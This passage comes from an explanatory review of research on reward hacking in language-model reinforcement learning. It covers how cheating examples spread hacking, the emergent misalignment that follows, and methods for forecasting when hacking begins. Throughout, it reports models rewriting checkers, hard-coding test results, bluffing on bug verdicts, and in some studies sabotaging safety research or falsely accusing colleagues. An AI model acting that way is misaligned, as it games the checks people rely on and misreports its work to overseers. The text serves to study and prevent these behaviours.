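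This was enough to change what some models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still almost never hacked after SFT, but their hacking rates peaked between 80% and 90% during reinforcement learning. In a final test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96% of cases. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before SFT and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. The cheating examples therefore caused the hacking, not SFT in general.

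The rare cheats may have been especially easy to reinforce because o4-mini cheated on problems it could not solve. If a model learns to do the same, its cheats will tend to appear in groups where every honest attempt fails, and GRPO gives the only success in a group an especially large advantage.

The examples also influenced how the models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, almost always changed the checker, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without them, always changed the problem to match an answer it could reach. The researchers suggest that SFT had taught a particular way to cheat as well as a tendency to cheat.

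Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in a smaller set of 2,000 examples, and larger shares led to earlier hacking. They conclude that the share matters, but with a fixed number of examples, a larger share also means more cheats, so the number of cheats could explain the result instead. Comparing this experiment with the first suggests that the share matters more than the number, at least for Llama-3.2-3B. That model hacked less than 20% of the time when about 190 of its 15,599 examples were cheats, but about 80% of the time when 100 of 2,000 were.

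Honest examples may even have reduced hacking in a model prone to it. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only about 19% of the time when it had first been trained on the set in which 5% of the examples were cheats.

The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests, an AI judge classified 4% as hacks before SFT and reinforcement learning and 41% afterwards, though its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial. Most of these hacks tailored the program to the visible tests, which the Countdown examples had not demonstrated, so the model had apparently learned a broader tendency to take shortcuts.

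### Teaching a model about hacks in advance

The best-known study of reward hacking in a company's own training environments is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They either described the hacks in the system prompt, which contains a developer's instructions to the model, or trained the model on synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts, that mentioned the hacks. The second method resembles midtraining. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments where these hacks worked and which Anthropic used to train its real models.

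After learning to hack, the models also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Their behaviour included sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals (summarised in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training leads to much broader bad behaviour. When Anthropic's team stated in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked but largely did not become more harmful in other ways.

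One plausible explanation is that human-written text links cheating with bad character. A model that learns to cheat may therefore act more like the dishonest characters in its pretraining data, unless the prompt gives the cheating a different meaning. Pretraining would then influence both which hacks a model learns and how learning them changes its other behaviour.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Misalignment rose as hacking increased sharply, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. When the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never hacked. In a separate experiment, they had the model read documents that described hacking favourably. It then learned to hack sooner, after 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run.

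However, their environment provides little evidence about whether a model would choose hacking over honest work, because hacking was the only way to succeed. They deliberately gave the coding problems incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail, and the system prompt described the hacks.

### What the replication on open models found

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a replication using models that anyone can download. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on difficult programming problems with flawed scoring.

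The hacking reproduced well when the prompt described the hacks. All four models learned to hack for most KL penalty strengths, even though the prompt also told them not to. When the models could learn about the hacks only from documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did.

That difference does not show that GPT-OSS is more resistant as a family. The Olmo models started as base models and received only brief instruction training after training on the documents. The GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's full post-training, which may have made them less likely to use the hacks.

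The broader misalignment reproduced less consistently. It rose clearly in some runs and barely in others, and much of the rise came from a single test, in which the model can falsely accuse a colleague. One Olmo 7B model failed this test 65% of the time, but its failure rate across all the tests averaged only 12.8%. Even that model's increase was hard to separate from the drift in a similar model trained without an opportunity to hack.

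Two other findings differed from Anthropic's. Training on the documents made the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues found no such effect. Prompts that presented hacking as acceptable also did not clearly reduce misalignment. In a test with Olmo 7B, the two evaluations that usually showed the most misalignment gave their highest misalignment scores with these prompts.

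Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, went further and gave the models no knowledge of the hacks. GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 still learned to hack in varied coding environments. Both became more inclined to seek reward in some new settings but showed almost no broader misalignment. The researchers also told a model partway through training that hacking was terrible and unacceptable, and it too showed almost no broader misalignment.

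Describing the hacks in advance might therefore contribute to broader misalignment, perhaps by leading the model to treat hacking as a character trait, as Yudelson and Ivanov suggest for synthetic documents. But the choice of model may matter more. GPT-OSS 120B also showed little increase in misalignment in the UK replication when the prompt described the hacks. It can still become broadly misaligned, since Yudelson and Ivanov produced broad misalignment in both of their models through SFT.

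### Can the model hack, and will it?

A model may never hack because it cannot find the flaw or because it rarely tries. After the document training, Golechha and colleagues asked models general questions about reward hacking. The trained models mentioned the specific hacks in 25–30% of answers, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But on programming tasks without hints, the trained models still hacked extremely rarely. The documents had given them the knowledge to hack but little inclination to use it. In the Olmo models, reinforcement learning could amplify even a tiny inclination.

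EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* separates the ability to hack from the inclination to do so by telling some models to hack and giving others no such instruction. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw. It first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacks were faulty programs that passed weak tests.

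The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35% of the new flaws. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25%, while Qwen 3 32B exploited less than 5%. Since the two models had similar ability, this gap mainly reflects inclination. But both had just been trained on hacks, so the result shows how readily the habit spread to new flaws, not how often the released models would hack.

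EleutherAI found that Llama models were significantly less able to find exploits, even when told to look for them, so the group did not pursue these models further.

Other experiments suggest that Qwen's caution and Llama's weakness are not fixed family traits. In *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), small Qwen 3 models often ended up hacking in most rollouts, and the initial hacking rate alone did not determine when hacking took hold. In the games that Roth and colleagues tested, Qwen3.6-Plus hacked at an average rate of 22.7% without extra training, compared with 13.8% for GPT-OSS 120B. EleutherAI found the opposite order. The rates in the games depend on both how often a model found the flaw and how often it then used it.

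Llama 3.1 8B also gave opposite results in two studies. It hardly ever hacked in *Countdown-Code*, even after SFT that included cheats. But in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that it learned to hack when either prompts or synthetic documents described how. Gemma 3 12B and two Qwen2.5-Coder models did too. The tasks were difficult and the models rarely solved them honestly, so RL had few honest solutions to reinforce. The same model can therefore seem resistant or susceptible depending on the information it has been given and how hard the task is.

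Hu and colleagues used documents to teach all four models about the same three hacks, so their comparison is better evidence of the models' preferences than of their knowledge. Gemma and Llama then mostly used one hack, and the larger Qwen model mostly used another. The smaller Qwen model adopted the same hack as Gemma and Llama, but later and less often. Some of these differences may still reflect ability, since one hack can be easier than another for a particular model to write.

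Models from the same company can also behave very differently. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues showed models five programs written by an agent that had learned to hack, then gave them a new task. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 74% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 16%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. GPT-5.5's low rate more likely reflects a weak tendency to hack than an inability to do so, since it is a strong programmer and had examples to copy.

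Post-training probably accounts for many of the differences in how often models reward hack. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, which share a base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on SFT, exploited flaws in 0.4–0.8% of cases, while R1-Zero did so in 12–16%. The benchmark did not separate a model's inclination to exploit flaws from its skill at finding them, so part of the gap may reflect greater skill in R1-Zero.

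The same reinforcement learning can also affect models differently depending on their character training, which teaches a model how it should behave. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares a model trained on assigned rules with one trained on rules grounded in values. After identical training on tasks that rewarded hacking, the first hacked in 52% of cases on one coding benchmark and the second in 13%. After ordinary coding practice, the first hacked less often than the second (0.5% versus 6.4%).

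A model may also try to hack before it is able to. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes training runs in which a model first tried to rewrite its tests and failed, then returned to solving the problems honestly, and later began to hack successfully. Counting only successful hacks early in such a run would miss the first attempts. Ability can also limit how quickly a hack spreads once a model has found it. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for the features that earned a bonus, it produced three of them at least 95% of the time but the fourth, a strict format, 66% of the time. In training, the format hack also spread more slowly than the others once it had appeared.

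## Can bad behaviour be predicted before the training run?

A developer who wants to know whether a run will lead to reward hacking can begin by sampling the starting model and counting the hacks. Suppose 10,000 samples contain none. The hacking rate *p* could still be high enough to give such a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05

The upper limit on the hacking rate, at 95% confidence, is about 0.03%. At that rate, a run of a million rollouts would contain about 300 hacks for training to reinforce, even if hacking never became more common.

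Doubling the number of samples only halves the limit. To be 95% confident that a run would contain less than one hack on average, testers would need about three times as many samples as the run has rollouts. For R1-Zero, they would need about 16 million.

An average can also hide a problem that affects only a few prompts. Suppose a model hacks 10% of the time on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest, for an average rate of 0.01%. A test with ten samples per prompt would miss the behaviour about a third of the time. In training, a group of sixteen rollouts on that prompt would contain at least one hack 81% of the time.

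### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Because risk is often concentrated in a few prompts, testers can study how the worst cases get worse as they try more prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this approach to predict how a released model would behave over far more requests than its developers could test. They estimated the probability that each prompt would draw out an unwanted response. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, they found that roughly

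−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* / *n*^α

They fitted *C* and α to the ten highest probabilities in a small test, then extended the curve to larger *n*. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in *n*, so the formula predicts that one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 1% and one in 100,000 will exceed 10%.

A few hundred sampled responses are too few to measure a probability of 10⁻⁸, so in most of the experiments the researchers calculated the probability that a Claude model assigned to one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the network. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was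 a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

This method would be easier to apply to reinforcement learning in one way, because the developer already has the training prompts and doesn't need to guess what users will ask. But a hack can take many forms, so the probability of one specific text is a poor guide to the total probability of hacking. The method also assumes that the model stays the same, so it could help estimate how soon a run will produce its first hack, but it can't predict how fast hacking will spread once updates reinforce it. Jones and colleagues did not test it on training runs.

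### Borrowing reasoning from a model that hacks

Importance sampling is another way to measure rare behaviour. Testers sample from a second model that shows the behaviour more often. To correct for the difference, they count each hack as *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability that the original model would write that text and *q* is the probability that the second model would. If a hack has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in ten under the second, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000. The average over all samples then gives the correct rate of one in a million.

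Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling beat both plain sampling and a method that extrapolates from the model's logits in tests on small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studied the same kind of problem at probabilities as low as one in a billion. In both papers, the rare event was a single output token. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studied whole responses, using steering to make harmful answers more likely. Its estimates generally agreed with those from very large samples but needed far fewer responses.

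The method fails when the second model rarely writes the kind of hack the original model would most likely produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. A few samples with very large weights can then determine the whole estimate, and if those samples aren't drawn, the estimate is far too low.

EleutherAI ran into this problem when it applied importance sampling to reward hacking. The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on programming exploits and saved checkpoints during training. It also fine-tuned a second copy, the donor, on exploits without reasoning. When the donor then solved problems with reasoning, its reasoning often led to an exploit but resembled what the original model might write. The researchers gave the opening words of this reasoning to the model under study and let it continue.

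At the first checkpoint, importance sampling estimated the exploit rate at 3 in a billion. Ordinary sampling found about 3 in 10,000, although that figure was based on only a couple of exploits. The importance-sampling estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude across the early checkpoints. They came close to the measured rates only when exploits were already common enough to count directly, and some late estimates exceeded 100%.

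Much of the failure arose because the model apparently wrote code that exploited the flaw by accident early in training. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning for 35 of 56 successful exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The donor's reasoning was about exploiting the flaw deliberately, so it didn't cover the most common kind of exploit. Monitors can also learn less from a model's written reasoning at this stage, because accidental exploits earn the same reward as deliberate ones.

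The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI measured how quickly the estimate for each kind of exploit rose over the first two or three checkpoints, then used this to predict whether the model would eventually exploit that flaw more than 10% of the time. The method ranked all six cases where exploitation became common above all ten where it did not. The same method did little better than chance when it used reasoning written by Claude.

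This test was much easier than predicting a real run. Eight of the ten negative cases came from training on unrelated data and only two from the model trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from one that wasn't. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning because it let them run more experiments, its learning curve was more predictable, and their reinforcement learning software had compatibility problems with GPT-OSS. In reinforcement learning, when the model first finds an exploit can depend on chance.

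### Simulating the whole run

Even with a perfect estimate of the starting rate, a developer would not know when hacking will take over. Deng and colleagues built *SimHack* to predict the onset, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. They call the full set of choices behind a run its recipe, which includes the starting model, the prompt order, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt.

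For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack, and anything else. It does not represent the network's weights. In the main experiments, the prompts were 992 programming problems with a flaw that let a model substitute its own tests. The initial probabilities came from sampling the starting model 1,024 times on each problem.

At each simulated step, the program selects the prompts that the recipe would use and draws outcomes at random from their current probabilities. It gives the outcomes advantages, as GRPO does, and then adjusts the probabilities for every prompt, including those it did not draw. Leaving aside a term that smooths the changes over time, the update is

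Δ_new = Δ_old + η(*A* Δ_old + *b*)

Here Δ is how far the logit of a correct solution or a hack has moved since the start, relative to the "anything else" outcome. η follows the learning rate. *A* strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, while *b* adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. The simulator learns the strength of these effects from a few real runs.

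Suppose a model solves a problem 9% of the time, hacks 1% of the time and fails otherwise. If Δ reaches 4.5 for both correct solutions and hacks, the model will solve the problem 82% of the time and hack 9% of the time. Hacks would make up half of all responses only if their Δ reached about 6.8 while Δ for correct solutions stayed at 4.5. Hacking can therefore stay in the minority for a long time unless training favours it more strongly than correct solutions.

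To build and test the simulator, the researchers collected 325 GRPO runs on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 recipes and more than 19 million rollouts. In the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model with a single recipe, then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with the larger model. They simulated each recipe 100 times, because real runs with identical settings can differ widely.

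The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85, so the simulator was good at ranking the recipes by risk. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulator did better partly because it averaged over 100 simulations, whereas five real runs can easily be unrepresentative.

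These results are impressive, but the average error includes one easy case. Both methods had zero error for the recipe with the lowest learning rate. Runs that never reach the onset count as reaching it at the last step, so hacking probably never took over with that recipe. Excluding that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The simulator was also barely better than five real runs at predicting an unusually early onset, which may matter more to a cautious developer than the median onset.

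The researchers then used the simulator to choose among orders for the training prompts. In real runs, the four orders they selected delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. This result is stronger evidence than a good fit to past runs, because the predictions had to hold for orders the researchers had designed themselves.

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. But sampling the starting model 1,024 times on 992 problems produces about a million responses, while the average run in the dataset had about 59,000 rollouts. Developers can reuse those samples for every recipe with the same starting model, so the method is most useful for comparing many recipes and would save little for someone planning a single small run.

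### Why the starting rate is not enough

*SimHack* mainly shows that the initial hacking rate alone does not determine the onset of hacking. In one comparison, a model that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset. This seems to conflict with Prime Intellect's experiment, in which the company secretly rewarded certain words and the more common ones spread sooner.

The two results are consistent because the experiments varied different things. Prime Intellect changed the rewarded word and kept the model, prompt and training settings the same, while Deng and colleagues compared different models and recipes. When one model is trained under several recipes, its initial hacking rate is the same, so that rate cannot explain why the onset of hacking differs between recipes.

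The basic update formula suggests the same answer, because sampling before training measures a behaviour's probability but not its advantage, which changes as the model learns the task. The learning rate also affects how much each update changes the model.

Larger groups of rollouts are also more likely to contain a rare hack, and Deng and colleagues found that using larger groups could make hacking start earlier. They also found that hacking started earlier when easy problems came first than with many other orders. They suggest this is because the hard problems are then grouped late in the run, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks.

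The starting rate is therefore most useful for comparing possible hacks within one planned run, and less reliable for choosing between models or recipes. Even within a run, the most common fault at the start may not be the one that spreads. In a second set of *SimHack* runs, the prompts showed a few example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing only those. Faulty programs that happened to pass were fairly common at first. Programs that hard-coded the expected answers were much rarer, but they eventually became dominant.

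### Predicting when a model will bluff

For some rewards, developers can predict the direction of training from one success rate and the payoffs. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied models that must decide whether a program contains a bug. A model can prove that a bug exists by giving an input on which the program fails, but tests can't prove that a program is correct. A grader that relies on tests will therefore sometimes reward a false claim of correctness.

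In their experiment, the model always earned *b* for calling a program correct. It earned *r* for calling it buggy, but only with a valid failing input, which it found with probability *p* when it tried. On a buggy program, a false claim of correctness is a bluff with a guaranteed payoff of *b*. An honest attempt pays *pr* on average. In a GRPO group that contains both, the honest attempts have the higher average advantage when

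*pr* / *b* > 1

If *p* is 0.7 and *b* is 1, a reward of 1.25 for a valid failing input favours bluffing, because 0.7 × 1.25 is 0.875, which is less than *b*. A reward of 2 favours honesty, because it raises the product to 1.4.

The researchers measured *p* before reinforcement learning and tested this rule in seven settings, using Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The tasks included code, logic puzzles and mathematics problems on which the model could earn a safe reward by answering "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty at or below 20%, which they defined as collapse. This evidence is more convincing than a curve fitted to past runs because the rule uses no constants fitted to the results.

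Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest, because the model got better at finding valid proofs during training. In one setting with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs became less honest at first, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The researchers describe this as a race, in which *p* has to rise before bluffs crowd out honest attempts.

A test of this explanation replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, so getting better at the task no longer increased the reward. The average reward at the start was the same. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty collapsed in all nine runs with the lottery but in only two with the real checker. Two rewards that have the same average for the starting model can therefore lead to opposite results.

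Before running three new seeds at a ratio of 0.92, they also recorded a forecast. They gave each run with a checker a 4–13% chance of staying honest and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the runs with a checker stayed honest enough to count as a success, and all the lottery runs collapsed. This agrees with the forecast but tests the stated odds only weakly, since three failures in a row were likely anyway.

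Raising the starting model's success rate changed the outcome as the rule predicts. At one fixed pair of payoffs, none of three runs stayed honest when *p* was 0.66, but all three did after extra training raised *p* to 0.77. That training also settled the model's answers on the other logic puzzles, though, so the higher success rate may not explain the whole difference.

The simple threshold does not account for the effect of correct programs. Training rewards the verdict "correct" on those, which also makes the model more likely to give that verdict on buggy programs. In the code runs with a ratio of 1.25, honesty first fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A developer watching such a run could easily conclude that it had failed. When the researchers trained one model on buggy programs alone, the dip disappeared, but the model ended up calling every correct program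 buggy.

Rewarding models too heavily for finding bugs causes a similar problem. Bottman and Oblomkov used measurements taken before training to predict that models would call correct programs buggy more often at reward ratios above about 2.2. After training at a ratio of 2, the two code models called correct programs correct about as often as before. At a ratio of 3, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. Each result comes from one run per model.

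The exact threshold also depends on the algorithm. Ordinary GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, but these runs did not. The researchers calculate that, on one of their models, this division would move the threshold from *pr* = *b* to *r* = *b*. A developer would have to redo the calculation for their own algorithm.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used the direction of the initial update to predict whether stricter checking would suppress hacking. The prediction was correct in 33 of 39 runs, although the models already hacked in about a quarter of rollouts.

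### A warning 40 steps ahead

Once training has begun, developers can look for signs that a model is learning about a flaw before it exploits the flaw often. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) call the model's ability to learn about a flaw this way PRIME, after the initials of their paper's title, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on problems with incomplete tests that three known kinds of exploit could pass.

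At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two AI judges scored the answers. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which the model answered all three questions well.

The score crossed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began near step 164. The researchers define sustained hacking as hacking in at least 25% of rollouts in two consecutive checks. They chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these runs, so it may not give the same warning in others, although the score also crossed nearby thresholds before sustained hacking began.

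The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could. Among checkpoints at which fewer than 5% of rollouts were hacks, those with a low PRIME score averaged 5% hacking 20 steps later, while those with a high score averaged 37%. This is good evidence that the questions detect something that counting hacks misses. It doesn't show that training must produce this knowledge before hacking begins, because the early exploits EleutherAI observed often looked accidental.

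Another experiment shows that a low hacking rate can be misleading. After hacking had reached 40%, the researchers switched to the complete tests for 80 steps. Hacking fell to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed above 0.7. When they brought back the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run. If the original model hacked in fewer than 3% of its rollouts, the higher starting rate may explain part of the difference. Even so, a developer who sampled the model after the clean training would have had little reason to expect hacking to return so quickly.

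### What each method needs

The methods differ in how early a developer can use them. Some need only the starting model, while others need small reference runs or checkpoints from the run itself.

| Method | Tested by | What it needs | Models used to test the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from the worst prompts | Jones and colleagues | The model before training | Claude |
| Payoff threshold for bluffing | Bottman and Oblomkov | The starting model and the payoffs | Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 |
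| *SimHack* | Deng and colleagues | The starting model and small reference runs | Qwen3 |
| Trend in importance sampling | EleutherAI | Early checkpoints and examples of the hacks | GPT-OSS |
| PRIME score | Beigi and colleagues | Early checkpoints and examples of the hacks | Qwen2.5 |

Only the bluffing threshold has predicted bad behaviour during reinforcement learning in more than one model family. Aphale and Liu tested a screen of the starting model on two families, Qwen and DeepSeek, but it predicts whether training will improve a model's coding, not whether the model will misbehave. Beigi and colleagues also trained Llama and OLMo models and found similar PRIME scores and hacking rates at the end, but that doesn't show that the score gives equally early warning in each family. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model had the highest score of any model but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned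 models, so the same score can correspond to different hacking rates in different models.

*SimHack* predicted runs of a larger Qwen3 model from runs of a smaller one, but this is weak evidence that Qwen runs can predict GPT-OSS runs. When EleutherAI had earlier fine-tuned both models in similar ways, GPT-OSS was far more likely than Qwen3 to exploit unfamiliar flaws without being asked. A simulator fitted to how quickly hacking spreads in Qwen could therefore be badly wrong about GPT-OSS. The reference runs in *SimHack* also used the same prompts and the same flaw as the runs it predicted, and the researchers refitted the simulator for the flaw with visible example tests.

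None of these forecasts has been tested on a hack that the researchers had not already identified. EleutherAI came closest, because it trained the model under study on different kinds of exploit from those it tried to predict. But the donor model had to learn the tested exploits, so someone had to know about them first. Beigi and colleagues also trained detectors on a model's activations, and these still worked fairly well on a kind of exploit left out of their training. The detectors can therefore recognise unfamiliar exploits, but this doesn't show that they can predict when hacking will start.

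A stricter set of tests could help detect unknown hacks. Even if these tests are too slow to run on every rollout, a developer could run them on several thousand samples from the starting model and count the programs that pass the ordinary tests but fail the strict ones. The developer wouldn't need to know in advance how those programs exploit the ordinary tests. The count would also include accidental exploits, which a search for suspicious reasoning would miss.

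## Which motives spread when the reward cannot tell them apart?

Stricter tests can expose a program that cheats, but they can't show why a model wrote an honest one. The model may have based the program on what the user wanted, or on a guess about what would score well. Both approaches can produce the same program and earn the same reward. The difference may appear only later, when the model isn't being scored or when it expects to be able to fool the scorer.

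*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motive" for high-level features inside a network that influence its behaviour across many situations. A motive in this sense need not involve any felt desire.

### Good scores for different reasons

Reward-seeking means acting on what the model believes will be scored well, even when users or developers want something else. It is easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes the two with a coding example. Suppose a model notices that it could hard-code the expected test results, but solves the problem properly because it expects a grader to catch the hard-coding. That model is seeking reward without hacking. If it hard-codes the results because it expects that to score higher, it is doing both. A simple game-playing program can hack without seeking reward, because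 it has no concept of a grader.

If two motives lead to equally good scores, whether the more common one takes over depends on what else the model does. Suppose a model tries to help in 99% of rollouts and seeks reward in 1%, and solves half of the tasks either way. Both motives then have an average advantage of zero. Training makes correct answers more common but has no systematic effect on the motives' shares, which can still drift by chance. If some rollouts follow neither motive and usually fail, the more common motive pulls ahead, as in the mixtures of policies described earlier.

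An exact tie in reward is unlikely to last, because a model improves at what it practises. With 99 times as much practice, the helpful approach might soon earn more reward. The argument that reward-seeking could still win depends on training covering many different tasks.

### A toy scaling law

*Physics of RL*, an early 2026 post from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sets out this argument as a mathematical model. In the model, rollouts either contain reasoning about reward or don't, and four quantities determine which kind spreads.

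| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial propensity | How often the starting model reasons about reward | 1% of rollouts |
| Skill gap | The success rate with such reasoning minus the rate without it | 70% − 50% = 20 points |
| Learnability | How quickly each success rate improves with practice | The ordinary approach catches up after 100 units of training |
| Transfer | How much a change on one task carries over to another | A tenth of the change |

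On a single task, reward-seeking can become dominant in two ways. It can start with a higher success rate and spread before the ordinary approach catches up, or it can start with an equal or lower success rate but improve quickly enough to overtake the ordinary approach.

The softmax update from earlier shows how the race works. If *p* is the share of rollouts that seek reward, and *S* and *L* are the success rates with and without reward-seeking, then

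d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*²(1 − *p*)²(*S* − *L*)

With the values in the table, and assuming for simplicity that the gap stays at 20 points until it closes, reward-seeking grows from 1% to only about 1.6% of rollouts before its advantage disappears after 100 units of training. Reaching half of all rollouts would have taken about 270 units.

Training on more tasks changes the result because thinking about the grader can help on any graded task, while a trick for one kind of puzzle helps only on similar puzzles. Each task on which reward-seeking has an advantage therefore makes it more common on the others too. If a tenth of the push towards reward-seeking on each task transfers to each of the others, training on 18 tasks in parallel makes the push 2.7 times as strong, just enough for reward-seeking to reach half in 100 units.

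From a starting propensity of 0.1%, the same outcome takes about 244 tasks, and from 0.01% it takes about 2,500. Each tenfold drop in starting propensity requires roughly ten times as many tasks, which gives a nearly straight line on log-log axes. *Physics of RL* also finds a roughly straight boundary in its simulations.

Each added task in this example brings its own training, so variety and total training grow together. Variety can also help reward-seeking spread when the total is fixed. Suppose a run has 1,000 units of training. If they all go to one task, the ordinary approach catches up after 100 units, and reward-seeking stops growing at 1.6% of rollouts. If they are split evenly over ten tasks, each task gets only 100 units, so the skill gap lasts for the whole run. Reward-seeking would then pass half of all rollouts after about 270 units with full transfer between tasks, but would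 reach only about 4% with a transfer of one tenth.

The number of tasks needed for reward-seeking to win depends heavily on the update rule. Under the natural gradient, one task would be enough, whether the starting propensity was 1% or 0.1%. The example shows why task variety could matter, but a developer can't use it to determine how much variety is dangerous.

The post also simulates tasks that differ in similarity, difficulty and starting propensity. More variety still favours reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking has a higher average success rate and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills. The argument depends mostly on these two assumptions, and there are reasons to doubt both.

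One reader of the post suggests that narrower motives might make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. Another argues that if reward-seeking works only when the model already has the skills for a task, the extra reasoning about reward may not be worthwhile. In the post's model, this reasoning has no downside, and getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not improve the reward-seeking approach. The post says the second assumption is probably unrealistic, and that relaxing it would make reward-seeking more likely to win.

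Like reward-seeking, a habit of working out exactly what the user asked for would transfer well to many tasks. If the scoring always matched what users wanted, there would be no obvious reason for reward-seeking to score higher than this habit. An advantage for reward-seeking is easier to explain when graders have flaws, because a model that thinks about the grader can find them.

The post proposes testing all of this in language models built for the purpose. Researchers would use SFT to make reward-seeking common enough to study, then train the models on single tasks and on sets of tasks. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should be able to start out rarer and still take over when the set of tasks is more varied.

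### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It expresses the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities. The team checked the framework on several models and reinforcement learning pipelines. The team aims to find which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

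*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) separates the causes of a trait's rise with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) writes it as

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E[*w* Δ*z*] / *w̄*

For a language model, *z* can be 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for one without it, and *w* is the relative weight the update gives that response. Bars mark averages, E is the average over responses, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The first term, selection, is the change from making some responses more likely than others. The second term, transmission, is the change in the trait within the same response.

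Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of rollouts. It succeeds in 60% of those rollouts and 40% of the rest. If an update gives correct rollouts a weight of 1.1 and wrong ones a weight of 1, the average weight is 1.06 with the trait, 1.04 without it and 1.042 overall. The selection term is then

(0.10 × 1.06 − 0.10 × 1.042) / 1.042 ≈ 0.0017

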